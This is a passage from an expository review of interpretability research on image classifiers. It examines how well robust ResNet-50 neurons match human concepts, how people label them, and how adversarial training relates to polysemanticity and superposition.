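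Both heads use the same layer, so their neurons are equally easy to recognise. The heads differ in which neurons they rely on and how much of the decision five of those neurons account for. For the class "quill", for example, the sparse head of a robust ResNet-50 relies on neurons that seem to detect a feathery texture and a glass bottle in the background. A person who sees pictures of these two features has a fair chance of picking out the quill, and also learns that the network may be relying on ink bottles.

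The result supports the weak reading of the assumption, since people could not have done so well if the neurons' pictures had meant nothing to them. It also shows that recognising a neuron is of little use if the head relies on two thousand others. Singla and Feizi kept the dense head in their audits. Replacing it with a sparse head would give the auditor a shorter list, but of what a new classifier uses, and the original could still rely on cues that the sparse head leaves out.

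## How well neurons match human concepts when tested

A sparse output head gives an auditor a short list of neurons, but each one still needs a name. If someone labels a neuron "water", the name could mean any of five things:

- The images that activate the neuron most contain water.
- Images that activate it less strongly also contain water.
- Hardly anything except water activates it.
- It responds to most water, whether in a lake, a glass or a swimming pool.
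- People who look at its images independently call it water.

A neuron can pass some of these tests and fail others. When the concept is water, for example, a neuron that responds only to breaking waves may never fire on images without water, but it also doesn't fire on ponds. A neuron whose top images all show lakes may also respond, more weakly, to blue cars.

A label must also meet different conditions in each audit. Singla and Feizi use 65 heat maps for each class-neuron pair as masks, so the cue must also appear in images beyond the five that workers saw. In Barlow's decision trees, a low activation on a purse means "no buckle", which is correct only if the neuron responds to most buckles. Treating a high activation as "buckle" is correct only if little else activates the neuron.

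### Descriptions by crowd workers

Singla and colleagues ran the first large test of whether people can describe the neurons of a robust network. For each of Barlow's two ways of grouping images, they chose 60 classes by the robust ResNet-50's error rate, taking the 20 highest, the 20 lowest and 20 from the middle. For each class they kept the ten neurons with the most mutual information about the errors. This gave 1,200 visualisations, each with top images, heat maps and feature attacks. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 312 workers gave 5,971 answers, five for almost every visualisation.

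Workers wrote a name of up to three words and a description of up to fifteen, then rated on a five-point scale how easy the neuron was to understand and how confident they were. Both average ratings were above 3 for more than 800 of the 1,200 visualisations.

The workers also chose which view was most useful. They picked the heat maps in 43.18% of answers, the feature attacks in 17.67%, both in 32.14% and "none" in 7%. A majority chose "none" for only 11 of the 1,200 visualisations (0.92%). This is weak evidence that the visualisations show what a neuron detects, because a worker can find the heat maps more useful than the feature attacks and still not know what the neuron detects.

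Whether workers gave a neuron the same name is a separate matter. Singla and colleagues measured this with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. They averaged the vectors of the words in each description and computed the cosine similarity between every two workers' averages. Identical descriptions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Here are two neurons that workers found easy to describe and two that they found difficult:

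| Class shown | Workers' rating | Names they gave | Agreement on short names |
|---|---|---|---|
| greenhouse | easy | plant; colorful flowers; leafy greens; bunch of plants; plant | 0.41 |
| scuba diver | easy | tube or human; glowing faces; black; monkey-like; square face | 0.00 |
| goldfinch | difficult | flying yellow being; rock; yellow spot; circular feathered body | 0.26 |
| pole | difficult | long wooden beam; cube shapes; cells; rainbow hued circle; long pillars | 0.26 |

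The paper lists five easy and five difficult examples with their scores. Average agreement on short names is 0.24 for the easy neurons and 0.21 for the difficult ones, and on long descriptions it is 0.42 for both. Ten examples are too few for firm conclusions, but they show that several people can each find a neuron easy to describe and still describe different things. Agreement was highest for images with few, prominent objects, which give people fewer things to describe.

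These scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the similarity between descriptions of two different neurons for the same class. Two descriptions of different dog neurons would probably share some dog words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends measuring consistency with Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic, which corrects for chance:

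$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Correcting for chance would matter for the core and spurious labels in *Salient ImageNet*, because 86% of them are core. Two workers who each answered "core" at random 86% of the time would agree on 76% of the neurons. If the actual workers agreed on 88%, kappa would be only 0.5.

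### Descriptions by engineers

Singla and colleagues also interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft, all with experience of vision tasks. Each spent an hour investigating the errors of the robust ResNet-50 as if their team were about to deploy it. They inspected two groups of images, such as all those the network had classified as a barbershop. For each group, they had a decision tree for the errors and pictures of the neurons in the tree.

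Ten of the 14 participants could describe the neurons for both groups, and the other four for only one. Some of these four had a neuron that mixed concepts, such as sky and wires. Some had trouble seeing how a neuron's activation related to what was in the picture and wanted more than the five examples they had.

That makes 24 successes out of 28, but half of the groups were easier than average. To help participants get started, each person's first group came from a list of five whose most important neurons crowd workers had rated easy to describe. The second group was chosen at random. If all four failures occurred in the random groups, the success rate for those groups was 10 out of 14.

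The engineers' descriptions led to plausible ideas for fixes, most often collecting more varied photographs. One participant noticed what looked like a hair detector in the decision tree for seat belts and said the network should not use it. Another said the network used the same features for zebra patterns and spatulas. The study had no correct answers to compare the descriptions with, so it shows that engineers could form a hypothesis about most neurons, but not whether those hypotheses were right.

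### Does the cue persist beyond the top five images?

Singla and Feizi checked whether a label given to five images also fits the 65 images they use as masks. For each of the 160 neurons labelled spurious for some class, they showed five workers two panels of images with heat maps. One panel had the five images with the highest activations among the 65, and the other had the five with the lowest. Workers said whether the heat maps in the two panels focused on the same attribute or on different ones, or whether a panel was unclear. For 152 of the 160 neurons (95%), most workers chose "same". Singla, Moayeri and Feizi later extended the range to the 260 most activating images of a class and reported 95.3% over class-neuron pairs.

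This is good evidence that the masks are usable, which the check was meant to test. It is weaker evidence about the neurons, because even the lowest of the 65 activations is in the top 5% for the class. The workers also did not have to name the attribute, so two of them could both answer "same" while one was thinking of water and the other of reeds.

The check also did not measure how often people say "same" when that is wrong. A comparison test could use a different neuron of the same class for the second panel. If workers still often chose "same", perhaps because both sets of heat maps fell on the area around the duck, the 95% would be less impressive.

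### What the audits left uncontrolled

Both groups of auditors tested only neurons they had selected as important. This sample is reasonable for the weak reading of the assumption, but the other neurons in the layer might be harder to describe.

In both studies, the images for each neuron also came from a single class. A worker who writes "feathers" for five pictures of drakes will therefore often describe the pictures correctly, regardless of what the neuron responds to. Heat maps reduce this problem but do not remove it, because even a random direction in the layer would produce a heat map with red somewhere on or near the drake.

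A control would have helped with both problems. Singla and colleagues compared pictures of robust and standard neurons for five classes and judged the robust ones far more interpretable, but they left it to others to repeat the comparison with crowd workers. The main text of Singla and Feizi's paper also reports no test of standard neurons or random directions. From these studies alone, we cannot tell how much of the workers' success is due to robust training, the choice of neurons as axes, or the photographs.

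### Predicting which image activates a neuron

A stricter test asks people to predict how a neuron will respond to new images. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran such a test on nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. In each trial, a crowd worker saw nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it least, then picked which of two new photographs activates it more. One photograph was among those that activate the neuron most in all of ImageNet, and the other was among those that activate it least. Guessing would be right half the time.

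The test has a correct answer and doesn't require anyone to name a concept. The images can come from any class, so if a neuron responds to water in some classes and to kitchens in others, its examples include both. Zimmermann and colleagues also chose 84 neurons at random from each network and had 30 people judge each neuron.

The 18 example images were photographs in one version of the test and synthetic pictures made by gradient ascent in the other. With synthetic pictures, people did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also did better on it than on every other network except GoogLeNet, for which researchers had originally developed the visualisation method. The two ResNets have the same architecture and went through the same procedure, so this comparison is cleaner than the one by Engstrom and colleagues, who compared a robust ResNet-50 with VGG16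 and GoogLeNet. The result supports their claim that robust training improves pictures of neurons.

People shown photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that neither architecture nor training scheme improves interpretability, and they do not single out the robust network as an exception. Photographs helped far more than synthetic pictures for every network, including the robust one.

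Robust training seems to make neurons easier to draw, but little evidence suggests that it makes them respond to more recognisable things in photographs. This matters for the audits because their workers relied mostly on heat maps laid over photographs.

This result may not apply directly to the auditors' neurons, for three reasons. The test had no heat maps, and these might help more for one network than another. Zimmermann and colleagues also designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller advantage. Most importantly, they chose neurons by first picking a layer at random from the whole network. ResNet-50 has over a hundred layers of the kinds they included, so on average fewer than one of its 84 neurons would come from the last hidden layer. If robust training helps mainly in that layer, the study's results would hardly reflect the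 benefit.

### Replacing the crowd workers with a formula

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 neurons in GoogLeNet alone this way would cost about $25,000. A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their program uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two pictures look, to compare images.

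Let $q^+$ be the new photograph that activates the neuron strongly and $q^-$ the one that activates it weakly. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a photograph and a set of examples. The predicted chance of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. The score is high if each new photograph looks more like its own set of examples than like the other set. Averaging over 20 trials gives a neuron's machine interpretability score.

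Across individual neurons, this score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human answers allows. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to pick the 42 most and 42 least interpretable untested neurons in each of two networks, and recruited 236 people to judge them. As predicted, people did best on the neurons with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

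They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. The network averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). The collection includes robust ResNet-50s, but the paper does not discuss how they compare with the standard ResNet-50.

The scores started high in the earliest layers, fell over the first fifth of a network, rose steadily after that, and dropped again in the last tenth. The rise is consistent with the common view that later layers are better places to look for concepts. The final drop is a drawback for auditors, who work at the very end of the network.

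Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked a standard ResNet-50 through training. Its neurons scored above chance before training, apparently because many responded to colour. Their average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The paper's tentative explanation is that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which people understand easily, and later replaces them with more complicated ones.

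The result for the untrained network shows that judging neurons by their top images can be misleading. A neuron with random weights can have mostly blue top images, and a person can use "blue" to predict which photograph will activate it. That makes blue a human concept in Freiesleben's sense, but it is not evidence that training taught the network about water or sky.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes a similar approach, with separate measures for clarity and polysemanticity. Clarity is how easily someone can see a common theme in a neuron's example images, and polysemanticity is whether those images contain several distinct meanings. The software computes both from a numerical representation of what each image shows, and user studies compare the results with human perception. Separate measures are useful because a neuron with two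 clear themes and a neuron with none could both get a low overall score. However, any measure based on a neuron's example images depends on which images are used.

### Robust neurons detect simpler things

None of the tests so far checked whether a neuron misses instances of its concept, or how much else activates it. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, came closer by running Network Dissection on robust networks, using Bau and colleagues' overlap score (IoU) with about 1,400 marked concepts.

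Write $P$ for the share of the neuron's active area that lies on the concept, and $R$ for the share of the concept's area that the neuron covers. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1}{1/P + 1/R - 1}$$

so a neuron needs both a high $P$ and a high $R$ for a high score. The threshold for a detector is only 4%, which a neuron reaches if half of its active area is on the concept and it covers about 4% of the concept. Such a neuron can be useful, but it is far from one that responds to all water and nothing else.

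Chen and colleagues trained robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with the same settings as Engstrom and colleagues, and compared them with standard versions. In ResNet-50 they tested 3,904 feature maps from five layers. This total equals the sum of the widths of the network's main stages (64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048), so the maps behind the auditors' neurons seem to make up more than half of the sample.

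In all three architectures, adversarial training produced more detectors of colours and textures and fewer detectors of objects and parts. In GoogLeNet, the number of colour detectors doubled and texture detectors rose by 34%, while object detectors fell by 20% and part detectors by 26%. In ResNet-50, about 10% of the neurons moved to the simpler categories of colour and texture. The increases were often larger in the later layers. The object detectors also shifted towards simpler concepts. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer neurons for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 40 more for sky.

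The robust neurons were also slightly more selective. On average, a robust neuron overlapped by at least 1% with 22.43 concepts, compared with 26.07 for a standard neuron, and Chen and colleagues saw a similar trend in ResNet-50. For example, the top images for a neuron labelled "striped" in the fifth layer of the robust AlexNet show grids and zebras, while those for a "striped" neuron in the standard AlexNet include dog faces. But 22 is still a lot of concepts for a neuron that is supposed to detect one, even though some of them, such as "sky" and "blue", naturally occur together.

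This gives the assumption some support, though not the kind the audits suggest. Stripes and sky are human concepts, and a robust neuron seems a little more likely than a standard one to respond to only one visual pattern. But Barlow's best-known examples are a buckle and a dog collar, and detectors of parts became rarer in this measurement. Auditors may find such neurons mainly because they look at one class at a time. A neuron that responds to any thin band around a cylinder would look like a collar detector if every picture were of a dog.

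The simpler concepts also fit the training results of Zimmermann and colleagues. If networks are easiest to understand when their detectors are simple, robust training may improve interpretability partly because the network learns simpler features. That would also be consistent with the robust network's lower accuracy.

Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that a neuron's label may not fully describe its role in recognition. Robust networks rely on shape much more than standard ones do. Given images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, they followed the shape 67% of the time, compared with 25% for standard networks. When Chen and colleagues set neurons to zero one at a time in the robust AlexNet, those with texture labels mattered about as much for recognising shapes as for recognising textures.

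In the standard AlexNet, a neuron labelled "spiralled" responds to circular patterns, including car wheels and clocks. Removing the neuron changed the network's answer for 18 images it had recognised by shape and 22 it had recognised by texture. The label describes a pattern that activates the neuron, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the neuron's role in the network is to detect spirals.

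### When a neuron's picture is misleading

Feature attacks are meant to settle cases where photographs and heat maps are ambiguous. This works only if the generated picture shows what activates the neuron in ordinary photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) question whether pictures made by gradient ascent do this. They call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a neuron's picture without changing how the neuron behaves on relevant test images.

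Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that the synthetic pictures of what neurons detect became arbitrary, while the response to photographs stayed almost the same. Few auditors need to worry about tampering, so their check on untampered networks is more relevant. If a neuron detects cats, a good synthetic picture of what it detects should contain cat features such as paws and fur, so it should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does. The researchers compared the two layer by layer and found that the network mostly processed the synthetic pictures along different paths. They also proved that visualisation can be guaranteed to be reliable only for someone who already knows a lot about the network's structure.

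Robust training might help here, since it removes many of the small patterns that can drive a standard neuron without appearing in photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's results suggest that it does, because people learned more from the robust network's synthetic pictures. But people learned even more from photographs, and Feather and colleagues found that robust networks still respond to some images that people cannot recognise. A feature attack also starts from a photograph instead of noise, which may keep it closer to the normal path, though the limit of 500 lets it move far from that photograph.

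The path check would be simple to run on the auditors' network. One could apply the feature attack to pictures without wires and compare their activations in each layer with those of photographs that activate the wire neuron. If the attacked pictures with visible wires produced activations similar to those of real wires, the attack could be trusted to separate wires from cougars. Until then, it seems safer to use attacks to generate hypotheses and to test these on photographs, for example by comparing cougars with and without wires.

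### The middle of the range

People label neurons by looking at the images that activate them most strongly, but the audits use activations from the whole range. In Barlow's purse example, the tree splits the class at a threshold near the middle, and nobody labelled the neuron by looking at purses near that threshold. The importance score in *Salient ImageNet* likewise averages over every image that the robust network assigns to the class. If 65 of 1,300 images activate a neuron at 3 on average and the others at 1, those 65 supply only about 14% of the neuron's importance.

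A neuron can detect a concept reliably at its highest activations but poorly at middling ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,300 images of drakes, 300 contain water and 1,000 do not. The water neuron's activations form a bell curve in each group, with a mean of 2 for images with water, a mean of 1 for those without, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. About 96% of the 65 strongest images then contain water, and even near the weakest of the 65 the share is over 90%. This neuron would easily pass the check with two panels. But at an activation of 1.5, only 23% of the images contain water. A decision tree that split at 1.5 would send 411 images to the "water" side, and 159 of these (39%) would contain no water.

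This happens in the example because images without water are more common, so even a small share of them outnumbers the images with water in the middle range. The neuron is still informative about water, and ranking images by its activation would put most of the images with water near the top. But an activation above the threshold doesn't always mean that the image contains water.

Zimmermann and colleagues have the best evidence that this is a practical problem. They repeated their test on a standard ResNet-50 and on one trained on images with captions, but replaced the most extreme photographs with less extreme ones. When the more strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile of the neuron's range, people's accuracy fell sharply, and almost to chance if the examples were synthetic pictures. Accuracy fell further with photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

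The 99th percentile is still very high. About 12,800 of ImageNet's training images lie above it, so for a class that activates a neuron strongly, all 65 images used for a set of masks might be in that group. Some loss of accuracy is expected in the harder tests, because the two photographs differ less in activation. But Zimmermann and colleagues also found that the neurons people understood best in the easy test did not necessarily stay clear in the harder ones, so the clarity of a neuron's top images is a poor guide to how clear it is on other images.

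The weaker images might belong to a different mode of the neuron's behaviour, in which case it would be unfair to expect the top images to explain them. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the activations of 15 GoogLeNet neurons and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This does not rule out multiple modes, because two groups of images with similar average activations can merge into one peak, as the two groups of drakes do in the example above.

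They did not run the harder tests on the robust ResNet-50. Its neurons might perform better, since Chen and colleagues found them somewhat more selective, or their performance might decline in the same way. Testing this would mostly require changing which images people see. For each neuron, researchers could sample photographs from several levels of activation, hide the level, and ask people whether the named cue, such as water, is present. If the share of photographs judged to contain water rose steadily with activation, the neuron would be suitable for ranking images. If the share was high only at the highest activations, an auditor could use the neuron to find examples of water but should not interpret its lower values.

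The engineers who could not connect a neuron's appearance to its activation were asking for something similar. A gallery of images from the top, middle and bottom of the neuron's activation range would help them, provided the heat maps all use the same colour scale, which Barlow's do not.

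## Neurons that respond to several concepts

Auditors look at a neuron's images one class at a time, so they can miss that the same neuron also matters for other classes. It may detect the same thing in those classes or respond to something unrelated. Only an unrelated response contradicts the idea that each neuron encodes one human concept.

### One concept in two roles

In the harmless case, a neuron responds to the same thing in every class but is core for some classes and spurious for others, like the mountain detector described earlier. In another example, from *Spuriosity Rankings*, neuron 595 of the robust ResNet-50 responds to flowers, which are core for the class "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

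Of the features that workers judged spurious for one class, 63.8% are core for another. For instance, a neuron that responds to the metal body of a car is spurious for "car wheel" but core for classes that are kinds of car.

The percentage of spurious features that are also core for another class was likely to be high whatever the neurons responded to. Workers labelled 5,000 class-neuron pairs in a layer of 2,048 neurons, so some neurons had to be shared between classes. The 4,370 core labels average about 2.1 per neuron. If they had fallen on neurons at random, about 88% of the spurious features would have been core for some other class. The percentage therefore does not measure how many neurons respond to several concepts, or show that the shared neurons each respond to only one.

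Many of the shared neurons probably detect a single concept, as neuron 595 does. To confirm this, one could adapt Singla and Feizi's two-panel check. One panel would show the daisies that activate the neuron most, and the other would show the monarch butterflies. Workers would then say whether the heat maps mark the same thing in both.

### Two concepts in one neuron

*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and if changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for both. The second condition excludes responses that the rest of the network does not use. This condition is easy to check in the last hidden layer, where the weights show which classes a neuron affects.

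Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues found a neuron that responds to several concepts in a standard ResNet-18 while testing MILAN, a program that describes neurons in words (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022). MILAN takes the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active regions marked, and looks for a phrase that fits those regions better than it fits neurons in general. They trained it on descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. Three people described each neuron, and their instructions said that the regions might show "several different things", an option that the workers who labelled *Salient ImageNet* did not have.

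The ResNet-18 neuron connects directly to the output head, and MILAN's description of it includes both animals and vehicles. Its weights indicate that it strongly influences the scores for the hermit crab, jeep and amphibian classes.

Hernandez and colleagues also tried to exploit the neuron by pasting objects into unrelated photographs. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the network classified the image as "amphibian", which is ImageNet's class for amphibious vehicles. The answer was therefore reasonable, although they present the label as unrelated to the vehicle. The weights are better evidence that the neuron mixes concepts, since a hermit crab has little in common with a jeep.

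For some odd pairs, it is harder to judge whether a neuron detects one concept or two. Another neuron in the same study responds to dog faces and cupcakes, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as perceptually similar. It may detect a visual pattern they share that people have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows for concepts like this, so the neuron might count as detecting a single concept. An auditor who had seen it respond only to dogs would still misunderstand what it detects.

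Hernandez and colleagues tested how much such neurons matter to a ResNet-18 network. They scored each neuron by how far apart in meaning the words in its description were, then deleted the highest-scoring neurons first, 2% at a time. Accuracy fell much less than when they deleted neurons at random. This is mildly good news for audits, which select neurons for their importance. However, high-scoring neurons were more common in late layers, where auditors look. The score is also only a rough measure of whether a neuron mixes concepts, because describing a single scene can take dissimilar words.

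Robust networks also contain mixed neurons. Some of the engineers who tested Barlow reported one that responded to both sky and wires. A mixed neuron causes trouble mainly when both of its concepts appear in images of the same class. Suppose an auditor labels a neuron "vehicle" after looking at jeeps, but it also responds to dogs. If the auditor ranks the jeep images by the neuron's activation, an image with a dog in the passenger seat will rank too high, and its heat map will cover the dog as well as the jeep.

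### Three features in two neurons

The most common explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has neurons. A small example shows how this works. A layer has two neurons and has to encode three features, which it places at 0, 45 and 90 degrees:

| Feature | Direction | Effect on neuron 1 | Effect on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 0° | 1 | 0 |
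| wires | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| water | 90° | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to stripes and wires, and neuron 2 responds to water and wires. Both are polysemantic.

To estimate how much of a feature is present, the next layer can project the activations onto that feature's direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write out what this gives. Let $a_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1. The activations are $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, and the readout of feature $j$ is

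$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. The directions for stripes and wires have a dot product of 0.71, so adding an amount $e$ of wires raises the readout for stripes by $0.71e$, even though the image has no more stripes. The readout for water rises by the same amount. If the network stops encoding wires, the interference disappears and each neuron responds to only one concept.

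A network can tolerate some interference because most features are absent from most images. It can also remove small errors with a ReLU and a negative bias, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Suppose the direction for stripes overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. A photograph without stripes that contains two of these features at full strength raises the readout for stripes by 0.2. A bias of −0.3 makes the total negative, so the ReLU outputs zero.

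An attacker can overcome the bias by adding all 50 features at a tenth of their full strength. Together they raise the readout by 0.5, so the network responds as if the picture contained stripes. The change may look like noise to a person, because it is a faint mixture of 50 unrelated features. If adversarial examples work this way, mixed neurons and adversarial vulnerability have a common cause, and adversarial training might reduce both.

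Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism in small networks where they knew every feature. Each network had to pass evidence for a number of classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They calculated the best possible attack from the layer's geometry and compared it with the attacks that gradient descent found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. It was zero for random perturbations.

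They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can have other causes. Removing those other causes could therefore make a network robust even if its neurons still responded to as many concepts as before.

It is also unclear whether the auditors' layer encodes more features than it has neurons. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 reads 1,000 class scores from 512 neurons, so the class directions have to overlap. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons for the same 1,000 classes and could give every class its own perpendicular direction. It would need superposition only if it encoded more than 2,048 features. That is plausible, because the inversions by Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the layer keeps many visual details that the classes don't require, but nobody can count these features directly.

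### Feature purification

An earlier theory explains how adversarial training could make neurons more selective even in a layer that is not crowded. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that ordinary training gradually adds small "dense mixtures" to a network's hidden weights, so a neuron ends up with a large weight on its main feature and tiny weights on many others.

An ordinary image contains only a few features, so the tiny weights add almost nothing to the neuron's activation. An attacker can change many features slightly so that their effects add up, as the 50 small overlaps did in the example above. A summary of the work by Microsoft mentions such a perturbation, which changes a network's answer from "panda" to "papillon dog". According to the theory, adversarial training removes the mixtures and leaves the main feature in place.

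Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in which each input combines a few features. For deeper networks, they report experiments on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and ResNet-34, including pictures of neurons before and after adversarial training.

If the theory is right, it limits how much robust training can help auditors. The purified neuron had the same main feature before robust training, so the photographs that activate it most should hardly change. Its synthetic pictures should improve a lot, because gradient ascent on the original neuron can exploit all the tiny weights at once. These predictions match the results of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in which robust training helped people with synthetic pictures but not with photographs.

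Purification is also no reason to expect a neuron that responds to both animals and vehicles to stop responding to one of them. Both activate it strongly, so neither is part of a weak mixture.

### Toy models with known features

Gorton and Lewis tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition itself. They started with toy models, following Elhage and colleagues. Each input is a list of 100 numbers that represent features, and many of them are usually zero. The model compresses the list into 20 hidden units, then reconstructs it. When features are nonzero less often, they interfere with each other less often, so the model represents more of them in the 20 units.

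Each feature the model has learned has a weight vector of length about 1. The sum of the squared weights therefore approximates the number of learned features, and dividing it by the number of hidden units gives the number of features per unit. A ratio above 1 means the model is using superposition.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these models, varying how often each feature was present, from every input to a tenth of inputs. They attacked the models with input changes of up to 10% of the average input length. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

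Models trained with half of the loss coming from attacked inputs had fewer features per unit than models trained without attacks at the same level of sparsity. In the most closely compared pair, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the model without adversarial training. But adversarially trained models were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so how a model arranges its features seems to matter too.

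Elimadi (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* to find out which features the robust models drop. He used the same 100 features and 20 hidden units, and tested four sparsity levels, with features present in 10% to 22% of inputs. The adversarially trained model dropped more features than the standard one at every level.

Elimadi then decided in advance which features would be fragile. He multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 to represent robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. The adversarially trained model kept the 30 robust features and dropped the 70 non-robust ones at all four levels of sparsity, while the standard model dropped none at the two highest levels.

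The design makes this striking match hard to avoid. A faint feature never exceeds 0.2. At the highest sparsity, a typical input contains about three strong features with values near 5.7, so its length is about 10, and the attacker may make a change of length 1. That change is enough to fake 25 faint features at once, so a model under this attack gains little by encoding them. Leaving out a faint feature with a value of 0.2 also adds only 0.04 to the squared error, while leaving out a strong one can add 36.

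Elimadi describes his features as an approximation and notes that the model reconstructs its input instead of classifying it. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding fragile features, as happened when the two-neuron layer stopped encoding wires, but it doesn't show that this happens in large classifiers.

### Evidence from ImageNet networks

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them. If a layer encodes more features, with more overlap between them, the reconstruction should be worse.

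They applied this to existing ImageNet networks, one standard and the others adversarially trained with budgets of 1, 3 and 5. For each network, they trained autoencoders that could use 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time. Reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks. The paper calls these networks ResNet-18s, but the layer widths it lists, from 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50. If they are ResNet-50s, the result applies more directly to the auditors' network.

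Gorton and Lewis write that they know of no other change that could lower the error. But the shift towards simpler concepts that Chen and colleagues found in robust networks might also lower it. If a robust network's activations vary in fewer ways from image to image, an autoencoder could reconstruct them more easily, even if the features overlap as much as before.

A second experiment counted the dictionary directions active for ordinary and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for ordinary images and 351 after a multi-step attack, as expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. However, a one-step attack raised the average only to 128. Attacks also produce activations that ordinary images never do, and an autoencoder might need more directions to reconstruct them even without interference.

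Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they rely on proxies and could not change the amount of superposition in a real network. Their results support the claim that robust training lowers superposition better than the claim that superposition causes most adversarial examples.

### When robust training adds features

Other measurements point the other way. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count a layer's features by how evenly it uses them. They train a sparse autoencoder on the layer and compute $p_i$, the share of the autoencoder's total activation that belongs to feature $i$. The effective number of features $F$ and the number per neuron $\psi$ are then

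$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i} \qquad\qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons. Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, $F$ is only 1.2. In a layer of two neurons, $\psi$ would be 2 in the first case, which means superposition, and 0.6 in the second.

In 100 toy models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In real networks the count depends on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

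They trained networks of several sizes on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10, with adversarial training of increasing strength. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, the number of features should have fallen everywhere. Instead it depended on how hard the task was for the network:

| Setting | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
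|---|---|
| two classes | up to twice as many |
| ten classes | up to 60% fewer, especially in early layers |
| one hidden layer, 8 units | fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| one hidden layer, 512 units | more, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | up to four times as many |

Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one that is short of capacity loses features. When they cut the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, its late layers no longer gained features, which fits this account. The account fits less well with some three-class tasks, where moderate adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them. The paper offers no explanation for this.

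The growth in late layers matters most to auditors, because they take their neurons from the last layer. But it doesn't prove that these layers now have more features than neurons. The figures are relative to each layer's own starting point, and a layer that goes from 0.2 effective features per neuron to 0.8 still has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The two studies may not conflict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a network with spare capacity on CIFAR-10 could lack it on ImageNet, where Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the studies also measured different things. If the explanation is correct, the auditors' ImageNet network probably has less superposition than a standard one. But someone who followed Singla and Feizi's advice and trained a new robust network on a small dataset could end up with more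 features in the late layers.

### Less superposition may not mean clearer neurons

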